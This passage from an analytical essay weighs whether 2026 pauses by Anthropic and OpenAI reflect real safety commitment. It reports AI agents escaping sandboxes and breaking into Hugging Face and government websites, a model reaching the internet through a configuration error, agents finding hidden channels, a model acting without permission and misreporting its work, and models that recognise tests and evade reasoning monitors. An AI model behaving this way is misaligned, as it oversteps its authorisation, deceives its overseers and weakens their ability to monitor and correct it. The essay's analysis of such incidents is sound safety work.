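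Tech Trenches bases the charge on dates. It argues that every warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits that this can't prove anyone timed them. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic had so many launches and financing events. Between June and November it filed for its share sale privately and then publicly, listed its shares, and released at least four sets of models. About 60% of the days in those six months fell within eleven days of one of these events, so a warning on a random date would usually have looked well timed.

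thezvi's *AI #162* reported that the public first heard of Mythos through a leak in late March. Anthropic therefore didn't choose when the attention began, although it did choose how to present the model afterwards. AISI's tests and Mozilla's repairs make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, though it may still have welcomed the publicity.

Scarce computing capacity is a stronger rival explanation. Commentators including Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, raised it. In the leaked draft of its announcement, Anthropic described Mythos as very expensive to run and said it wanted to make the model more efficient before any general release. The Wall Street Journal later reported that some officials opposed giving more organisations access partly because they doubted Anthropic had enough capacity to serve them all.

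Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because of the cyber risk. In his October post, Amodei treats the delay as a real sacrifice, which it would hardly have been if the company couldn't have served the model anyway. But limited capacity or unfinished safeguards would explain why the restriction lasted almost seven weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, when withholding Mythos was preventing less harm.

David Crawshaw, a software entrepreneur, offered a third explanation, that Anthropic wanted to reserve its best models for large companies on lucrative contracts and to stop smaller developers from training copies on the models' answers. Partners paid $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*. Crawshaw predicted that by the time the public got Mythos, the big customers would have something better.

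| Main reason for the restriction | What it would lead one to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk | Release once safeguards work and partners have had time for repairs | Public release with safeguards after nine weeks |
| Scarce capacity | Release once the model is cheaper to run or Anthropic has more chips | A large deal for computing capacity in May; a much lower price by September |
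| Publicity | A loud announcement, with release when attention fades | A loud announcement, but after a leak |
| Selling to large customers first | The best model stays reserved for them | The public got the same underlying model on the same day as trusted partners |

Crawshaw's prediction failed in June, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, though Anthropic's pause in general releases that November could make it plausible again. The other explanations are harder to tell apart because the conditions behind them changed together. By the time Anthropic released the model to the public, the safeguards had improved, Anthropic's partners had made repairs, and Anthropic had rented a large data centre from SpaceX. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* gives the price of the public model in September as $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than partners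 had paid for Mythos Preview. The price cut suggests that the newer model was much cheaper to run, though Anthropic may also have reduced its margin.

Anthropic's internal records could settle much of this. If it had spare chips in April and May, the capacity explanation is wrong. If its managers had approved a public launch in April and cancelled it after the safety tests, that would be strong evidence for the stated reason. Minutes showing that they planned to limit access before anyone had tested the model's hacking ability would be evidence against it. A forecast of lost sales would show how much they thought they were giving up. Anthropic could show these records to an outside inspector without publishing them.

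## OpenAI pauses training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, July to November 2026

When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it feared what other people might do with the model. OpenAI's halts later in 2026 came after its models had themselves got into other organisations' computers during training or testing. OpenAI paused training in the summer and again in September, then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The September pause and the cancellation became public three days apart, but they had different causes.

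### The summer pause

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that can act on a computer, for example by running code. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected the test environment to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

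*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped using its most advanced models for research tasks in which they could run code or reach the internet, then restored the tasks one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the paper was published.

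The post described the two-week pause in the past tense and gave no dates, so outsiders seem to have learned of it only after it ended. Similarly, they learned of Anthropic's reasons for holding back the first Claude when that delay was almost over.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The two posts seem to differ on whether the large run had begun before the pause. In August OpenAI called it "planned", which suggests it had not begun, but in September OpenAI said it had "restarted" a run it had "previously paused". Interrupting a run is probably a bigger sacrifice than delaying one, because the company may have to repeat some of the work.

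OpenAI had another reason for the halt besides the break-in. On 7 August it had concluded that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to hack well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, classifies this level of ability as "Critical" and requires stronger safeguards for it, even during development. OpenAI decides for itself when a model has reached that level. But unlike Anthropic when it withheld Mythos, OpenAI would have broken a published promise if it had ignored its policy.

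Even a firm indifferent to safety would almost certainly have stopped some of this work. OpenAI's software had just broken into another company, OpenAI could not yet be sure of preventing a repeat, and the government had taken two of Anthropic's models offline weeks before. The longer hold on the largest run is somewhat better evidence of commitment, because OpenAI could have resumed that run with the others.

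The hold did not keep OpenAI's next product off the market. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The run was for later versions of the model. OpenAI said other safety work had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release, but did not say for how long.

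### The September pause

By September OpenAI had moved the training of its most advanced models to what it called an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages with no live internet connection. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get out and reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, testing and internal tool use for its most capable models. It disclosed the incident on 25 September.

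The two and a half hours appear to conflict with the procedure OpenAI had described in August, which expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. OpenAI may have given this alert a lower priority, but a model leaving a sealed environment seems like exactly the kind of event the rule was meant for. This apparent lapse is relevant to predicting how OpenAI will behave, as is the much longer pause that followed.

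OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the incident within five days. But it was already reviewing its agents' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, so a firm indifferent to safety might have expected the escape to become known anyway.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of their isolated environments, and hidden ways to communicate with one another. Business Standard reported that the agents also found weaknesses in almost all of the few connections OpenAI had kept for purposes such as logging. The company said none offered an easy route to the internet that an agent could have used while evading the monitors. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training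 after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

These repairs are better evidence than the length of the pause, because they show what OpenAI changed before it restarted. Some can be checked, since the company reported flaws in widely used software to its maintainers. But outsiders can't see most of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had not verified OpenAI's repairs to other flaws they had found earlier.

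According to the same article, OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that training had resumed. For 22 days, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. The company may have wanted to wait until software makers had fixed the flaws before describing them, which would be sensible, but it could have announced the restart without describing them. A company that benefits from people believing it has paused has a reason to announce the pause promptly and to delay announcing the restart.

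OpenAI has kept its ban on live internet access during training since the pause ended. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that the company would keep the ban until better safeguards justified wider access, but did not describe those safeguards. OpenAI can therefore lift the ban whenever it decides the time is right, and outsiders have no standard for judging that decision.

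### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it. OpenAI had designed the model to do more demanding work in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, with less human help. Mint reported that the escape eight days earlier involved a different model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. By her account, it fell short in two respects:

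- **Staying within its authority.** In tests it sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, Mint reported.
- **Reporting its work.** It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

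The model had improved on what Jain called "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. This improvement may have been part of the problem, because a model that gives up less easily is more useful but may also be more inclined to work around a restriction it should respect.

OpenAI's customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. The company had also launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, followed and was on sale by mid-November. Its name suggests that it is closely related to the cancelled model, but outsiders can't tell from a version number whether the two shared the training that caused the faults. If they did, OpenAI would need to explain why the smaller model was safe to sell.

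The decision to keep selling GPT-6 Astra also raises questions about how safe OpenAI requires a model to be. Before releasing it, OpenAI tested the model by giving it extremely difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But on the day the cancellation became public, AISI, the British testing institute, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on outside targets in 29.2% of its simulation runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

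AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, so the results don't show how often the released product would misbehave. But they do show that a model can stay fully within its authority in one set of tests and often exceed it in another. Outsiders therefore need to know which tests OpenAI used when it says a model didn't meet its standard.

### Whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same bar

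OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, along with a system card. By then the company had further reason to want a new product, because it was raising money and Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading within days (Bloomberg, 2026).

The published evidence that the new model met the bar is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what it calls "blocker deception". The card's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model does what people intend), particularly when working as agents. But they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

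The summary gives some reason to think that OpenAI had corrected the first fault, since GPT-6 Astra had done well on the company's own tests of staying within its authority. It gives less reason to think that OpenAI had corrected the second, since GPT-6.1 Astra had failed partly because of how it reported its work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was still worse at this than the model it replaced.

GPT-6.2 Astra could still have met OpenAI's standard. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra misreported 2% of its tasks, GPT-6.1 Astra misreported 8%, and OpenAI's limit was 4%. If GPT-6.2 Astra misreported 3%, the company was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and release GPT-6.2 Astra. But if the limit in September was 2.5%, OpenAI must have relaxed it. The card's summary compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't show whether the limit changed. To determine that, outsiders would need the cancelled model's scores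 on the same tests and the limit OpenAI used in September.

Even good scores might mean less than before, because GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the card, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test. thezvi therefore argues that similar scores are a sign of losing ground. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford had already warned, when OpenAI cancelled the earlier model, that training a model to pass the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the underlying problem.

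The card also reported that the models had become easier to trick into helping with dangerous requests, which led OpenAI to adjust what they would refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi praised OpenAI for reporting some of these problems plainly, but doubted that this kind of monitoring would stay very useful for long.

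The day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presented the training pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as part of a policy of pacing its work. The company now prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to the public. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. A written process makes future halts somewhat more likely, because staff no longer have to come up with their own reason to stop a launch. But the people who judge whether a model passes still answer to OpenAI or its foundation.

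### What the three halts cost

OpenAI kept selling its existing products throughout, so it gave up time and possible future sales rather than current ones. Press reports put its annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion at the end of September, although the second figure came from unnamed sources.

The estimates below use the same rough assumptions as the earlier Mythos estimate, that a new leading model raises revenue by 10% and that half of the extra revenue is profit. For GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to a model that was only weeks old, they use a 5% increase. An October release would have come 17 to 47 days before GPT-6.2 Astra.

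| Halt | Possible delay to new products | Annualized revenue | Estimated lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer pause | 14 days | $40 billion | $80 million |
| September pause | 11 days | $70 billion | $105 million |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | 17 to 47 days | $70 billion | $80 million to $225 million |

The longer hold on the largest training run could have cost OpenAI more than the summer pause. If OpenAI would otherwise have started the run on 20 July, it lost 39 days, worth about $215 million on the same assumptions, but the loss was much smaller if the run wasn't ready until mid-August. Adding the estimates together could count some losses twice, because the September pause may have caused part of the wait for GPT-6.2 Astra.

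These figures could be too high, because OpenAI can use its chips for safety research or to serve customers during a pause, and a delay in training doesn't always delay a product. They could also be too low if some customers switched to a competitor and never came back. But even $225 million is about 0.3% of a year's revenue at the September rate. GPT-6.2 Astra was also a better product than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed higher scores on several tests of professional work, at prices 20% lower. Customers who had waited may have been happy to buy it instead.

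The safeguards that OpenAI kept after the pauses may be more expensive than the pauses were. In August it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If that work cost a hypothetical $2 billion a year, monitoring would add $400 million. Training without the internet also adds costs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* that separating data centres from the internet would impose a "huge overhead" on a company that did it alone. He was describing a more drastic arrangement than the one OpenAI announced, in which researchers would have to work inside the data centres.

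These continuing costs would be a stronger signal if something obliged OpenAI to keep bearing them. The measures behind them also protect the company's own systems and make another break-in less likely, so a firm indifferent to safety might accept much of the cost anyway.

Fundraising gave OpenAI another reason to appear careful. In late September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a reputation for caution raised the price of the new shares by 1%, existing shareholders would gain about $300 million, more than any of the estimated losses in the table. There is no sign that this happened. By mid-November Bloomberg put the valuation at $1.25 trillion and reported that OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing until the next year. The lower valuation could have many causes, including the incidents that led to the halts.

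### Safety decision or product repair?

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes experts who mostly approved of the cancellation but were reluctant to rely on OpenAI's judgement. Barez called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short, but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called it "one small step on a much larger journey" and wanted governments to set enforceable rules. He added that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change people see.

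Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd to debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He is probably right about what OpenAI should have done. But if every carmaker would hold back such a car, his comparison suggests that the decision is weaker evidence of unusual commitment to safety.

Unlike Baronchelli's carmaker, AI companies regularly sell models with known faults and rely on filters and monitoring to limit the harm. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning and the system it was already using with GPT-6 Astra, which could automatically stop actions it classified as unauthorised. Instead it gave up the launch, and the news broke the day before its annual developer conference, when a new flagship model would have been welcome. This is the best reason to think that a safety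 process stopped a product the company wanted to sell.

The other reading is that OpenAI was repairing a product that would have sold badly or caused costly accidents. A business that lets an agent handle its accounts wants the agent to ask before doing something drastic and to report truthfully what it did. Customers would have noticed if it failed to do so, and a serious accident could have led to lawsuits.

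The timing also made a launch riskier for OpenAI. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the company apologised to Australia on the day it confirmed the cancellation, for responding poorly after its agents accessed government websites without permission. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had endorsed a call for AI companies to slow down. Releasing a model that had just failed tests of whether it would stay within its authority would have embarrassed him and invited regulators to step in.

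Both readings can be true, since a company may build a good safety process because it fears its customers and regulators. But they lead to different predictions. If OpenAI was only repairing a product, it should be less willing to stop a launch over faults that customers are unlikely to notice, such as a model's ability to recognise tests or evade monitors. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of both abilities than GPT-6 Astra in at least some tests, and OpenAI released it. That fits the product-repair reading better, though OpenAI may have sincerely believed its other safeguards were enough. OpenAI also published these results, which a company that cared only about sales would have left out if it thought it could.

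Suppose, as a rough guess, that a firm committed to safety had a 90% chance of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra in OpenAI's position, and an indifferent firm had a 60% chance. An observer who initially put the chance that OpenAI was committed at 30% should raise it to about 39%. The summer and September pauses do not justify two more increases of that size, because the same series of security failures led to all three decisions and gave any firm reason to stop.

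## Anthropic delays training its next model, autumn 2026

OpenAI's halts followed break-ins and failed tests. Anthropic says no incident prompted its decision that autumn to delay training its next model, and if its dates are right, it told investors before the delay began. For both reasons, the delay could be better evidence of commitment to safety than OpenAI's halts. But Anthropic had no announced launch date to miss, and almost everything outsiders know about the delay comes from the company.

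### What Anthropic stopped doing

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment before training its next generation of models. It had therefore moved pretraining "from November to January", a delay of at least six weeks.

These dates are consistent with a delay of exactly six weeks, from 30 November to 11 January, or of 13 weeks, from 1 November to 31 January. When the essay came out, the delay had lasted about four weeks at most and may have only just begun, so Anthropic had yet to bear most of the cost. The announcement was therefore closer to tying hands than to sinking a cost, since Anthropic would look bad if it started early and somebody found out.

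Anthropic also held back the general release of some new models because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Eadicicco reported that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. A company loses little by holding back its next product when its latest is three weeks old, though it loses more the longer it waits.

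Nolan's headline was not the only coverage to confuse the two halts. The summary of *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) said that Anthropic had delayed the model's release by six weeks. Mathur's headline, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, could lead a reader to expect a new product that month, although the article explains that only the training schedule moved. At best, Anthropic will start training in January, and training takes weeks or months. The confusion makes the delay sound easier to check than it is, because anyone can see whether a company has released a model.

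As its third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He hopes to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

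The 14-day rule probably slows Anthropic very little. Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so the company loses only the extra speed from the new one. If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 14-day wait loses 1.4 days of progress, and a 90-day wait would lose nine. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and safety research, and that the essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of what the new model did.

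The transfer of staff looks more expensive. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. If 150 people move and each costs the company $1 million a year, the transfer uses $150 million of staff time a year, and the work they would otherwise have done may be worth much more. Nolan reported that the first group would stay in their new jobs indefinitely, so of the four measures this is the closest to an installment cost. Still, some of the work protects Anthropic's own property, such as fixing security issues in its internal systems, which a firm indifferent to safety would also want to do. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 such issues.

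Amodei (2026) did not promise a training delay in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He argued that AI was advancing faster than companies could make it safe, citing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. He left limits on the speed of progress to coordination between companies and governments, which he said would let developers take time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

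By delaying its next model alone, Anthropic gave up the protection that coordination was meant to provide. It did not delay to avoid breaking a promise, so the delay is somewhat better evidence of what its leaders wanted. But it may have delayed to avoid embarrassment, since Amodei had just told the whole industry to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* includes readings of the September essay that range from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a plan that fell far short of what was needed. A visible sacrifice would have helped answer both complaints.

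### The prospectus and the essay

Anthropic disclosed the delay twice, to different readers.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | "More than a month" | At least six weeks, possibly longer |
| **Reason** | Protecting model weights from theft | Protecting model weights and improving alignment |
| **Presentation** | A risk to the business | A first step towards the rules Amodei wants in law |
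| **Main readers** | People deciding whether to buy shares | Legislators, the public, staff and competitors |
| **Legal exposure** | High, because Anthropic used the document to sell shares | Lower, though a listed company's chief executive can also be liable for misleading investors |

Anthropic's two accounts of the delay agree on its length but differ on the reason. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) and Tech Trenches both describe a passage in the prospectus about the theft of model weights. A firm with no interest in safety would also want to prevent that, because a thief could sell a copy of its most valuable asset. Improving alignment is a more distinctive sign of concern for safety, since much of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product. Anthropic gave theft as the reason in the prospectus, where it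 had greater legal exposure, and added alignment later.

There may be an innocent explanation. Investors care about theft, so a prospectus would naturally discuss it. Stolen weights would also endanger the public, because criminals could run the model without its safeguards. And Amodei wrote that the delay was "primarily" for these two purposes without ranking them, so he may not have changed his account.

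Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and affect its revenue. This warning is weak evidence that the delay was expensive, because companies list every risk they can think of in case investors who lose money sue over one they left out. The prospectus is better evidence that Anthropic chose the delay, because it would have been reckless to tell investors that a technical delay was a security decision.

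thezvi read the prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. In thezvi's reading, the core of the business plan is to use AI to speed up AI research, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In his essay a month later, Amodei called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". A company can consistently automate most of its research while insisting that people stay in charge. But a company with that plan has a strong reason to keep its waiting period short.

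The order of the two disclosures counts against the cynical explanation that Anthropic used the delay to help sell its shares. It could have published the essay before the sale, but it listed the delay among the risks and published the essay 11 days after the shares began trading. Existing shareholders still had an interest in the price after that. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that holders of up to 303 million restricted securities might be able to sell from 15 December.

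### Why the share price doesn't show that the delay was free

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November. They closed at $106.45, up $14.57 or 15.9%, WPXI reported. Tech Trenches admits it can't separate the effect of the essay from that of index funds buying the stock, but still concludes that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost". That goes too far, because investors could have counted the delay as a cost and still bought the shares for other reasons.

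The cost of the delay could easily be too small to see in the share price. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $67 billion a year. On the assumptions used earlier for Mythos and OpenAI, a six-week delay would cost about $390 million. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.3 trillion, so the loss would be 0.03% of its value, or about three cents a share. Even a loss 20 times as large would have taken only about 55 cents off the share price, which rose by $14.57 that day.

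Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus from 26 October, before the shares had a market price. They first learned on 30 November that it would last at least six weeks and could be extended, that Anthropic was moving staff and holding back releases, and that Amodei wanted a law to slow down the whole industry. Some may have liked the proposed law best, because Anthropic loses less by delaying if its competitors slow down too. The law's compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, and OpenAI published its own call for limits on AI the same day.

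Index funds were another source of demand, because the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic at that day's close. The shares had already risen about 11% the previous Friday and were up more than 3% before Monday's open, which EconoTimes connected to the index. But Eastmoney's *MSCI将于12月1日把Anthropic纳入大盘股指数* (2026) shows that the addition was public by 20 November, so traders already had time to buy in advance. Joining an index doesn't guarantee a rise either. SpaceX's shares fell almost 7% when it entered the Nasdaq-100 in July, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

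CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, gives several more explanations. Banks including Wedbush and William Blair had begun to recommend the shares, with price targets as high as $135. Bargain hunters had bought in after the price fell below the $83 that investors paid in the share sale. The article also credits the essay and Anthropic's work on encryption with easing some investors' worries. CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) reported that Anthropic published research that week on flaws in new encryption standards, and investors may have taken this as a sign of how capable its models were.

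An event study like those of product recalls usually requires several months of earlier prices, but Anthropic had traded on only six days before 30 November. In that time its shares opened at $111.50, fell as low as $73.85 and partly recovered. If a typical daily movement was 10%, a rise or fall of at least 15.9% would happen by chance on about one day in nine.

The researcher would then have to separate the essay's effect on the share price from the effects of everything else that happened that day. Prices from the minutes around its publication would help, because the index funds and the banks had no reason to act at that exact moment. Comparing Anthropic with other companies that MSCI added at the same close would give an estimate of the index effect. Neither method would separate the effect of the delay from that of the rest of the essay. That would require many announcements by many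 listed AI companies, some with a training delay and some without, just as the recall research required dozens or hundreds of recalls.

### Whether six weeks is a long time

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the gaps between competitors are small. He said the best American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of the largest usual gap between the American developers, and an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

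These gaps are Amodei's own estimates, and competitors' release dates are only a rough check on them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, lists what competitors released around the same time. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of programming ability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, on one index. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

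The list supports Amodei's claim, because competitors releasing models this quickly could do a lot in six weeks. If Kimi is as good as the index suggests, the Chinese companies are closer than he says and the delay was riskier for Anthropic. But a model can do well on one index and much worse in ordinary use. These companies also trained their models months earlier, so the release dates don't show how far along each was with its next one.

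The pace of progress also supports Amodei. The outside evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it previously made in 12.

Starting six weeks late may delay the finish by less than six weeks. Suppose pretraining would have taken 12 weeks, but during the delay Anthropic adds enough chips to train 25% faster. The run then takes 9.6 weeks, which recovers 2.4 of the six weeks. Researchers can also use the delay to improve the training data and methods, so the later model may be better than the one they would have trained in November.

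The delay would also have been stronger evidence of commitment to safety if OpenAI had been training at full speed at the time. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), said that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic fell behind Google but not much behind OpenAI, its closest rival.

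### Could the delay be a sham?

Some sceptics accuse Anthropic of lying about the delay, perhaps because the run was late anyway. An X user quoted by Freedom Bunker accused the company of missing its schedule and then presenting this as "heroic moral restraint". Others accept that the delay is real but argue that Anthropic gave up nothing by it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time and computers to refine them, as it would have done in any case.

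The first accusation is the weaker one. Anthropic told investors that it had chosen to delay, and they could sue if that was false. Another commenter argued that if the company were secretly racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle. If 200 employees knew that the delay was fake and each independently had a 1% chance of exposing it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would. Anthropic's staff do sometimes turn against it in public. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety concerns, spoke at the protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares were listed. But many employees own shares, so exposing a fraud would be expensive for them.

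Whistleblowers are much less useful for checking the second accusation, that Anthropic scheduled its safety work for a gap it would have had between training runs anyway. Employees would see the safety work taking place and have no lie to report, and only a few managers might know whether the company could have started training in November. Busy computers don't prove that the delay was a sham either, because even a sincere company would use them for something else during a delay, though this does reduce what the delay cost.

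Records could help here, as they could with Mythos. A plan from the summer that reserved chips for a November run would be good evidence that Anthropic gave something up by delaying. If the plan had always reserved those chips for other work until January, Anthropic gave up almost nothing.

Tech Trenches also stresses that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the shares were listed. These releases don't contradict anything Amodei had promised. Freedom Bunker reports that Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". So Anthropic chose a kind of halt that didn't affect its current revenue, just when new shareholders were watching that revenue most closely.

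RogerDearnaley replied that the delay was only one of several sacrifices that Anthropic made together, including moving researchers away from capabilities work. This argument is reasonable, because faking several sacrifices would be harder than faking one, but they are not independent evidence. The pretraining team had less to do while pretraining was on hold, so Anthropic gave up less by moving some of its members to security work than it would have in the middle of a run. The transfer will be better evidence if those people are still working on safety after the run begins.

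A third commenter thought Amodei was unlikely to fake a pause now, because he would lose trust for very little gain, but thought a fake pause was more likely once a company was within months of building an AI far more capable than people. Similarly, the indifferent firm in the earlier three-year example halted when it had little to lose by stopping and went ahead once it had a breakthrough product.

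Anthropic's lobbying gives sceptics another reason for doubt. In October, Politico reported on a draft federal bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. In an essay six weeks later, Amodei asked for testers with the power to block models and opposed broad limits on state laws. He may have changed his mind, and the company had already said it would revise the part about state laws. But a draft bill that a company promotes in private is usually better evidence of what it wants than an essay.

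### Critics who had already left

By the time of the delay, Anthropic had lost the trust of many of the people most worried about AI. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in the preceding months, some because they believed it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Days before the shares were listed, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The protesters outside its headquarters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

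These critics could accept that the delay was real and expensive and still reject Anthropic's strategy, because they object to what the company is building, and a six-week wait doesn't change that. The 14-day rule addresses their concern more directly, but it is only about a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require. A firm might choose a short wait because it is committed to safety but fears falling behind competitors that don't wait, or because it is indifferent to safety and gives up little by waiting.

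The critics also gave Anthropic a selfish reason to act. If its responsible practices attract recruits, as Amodei says, it has a lot to lose when safety researchers advise people to work elsewhere. Whether or not it cares about safety, a company gains more from visible safety measures when its reputation for safety is threatened.

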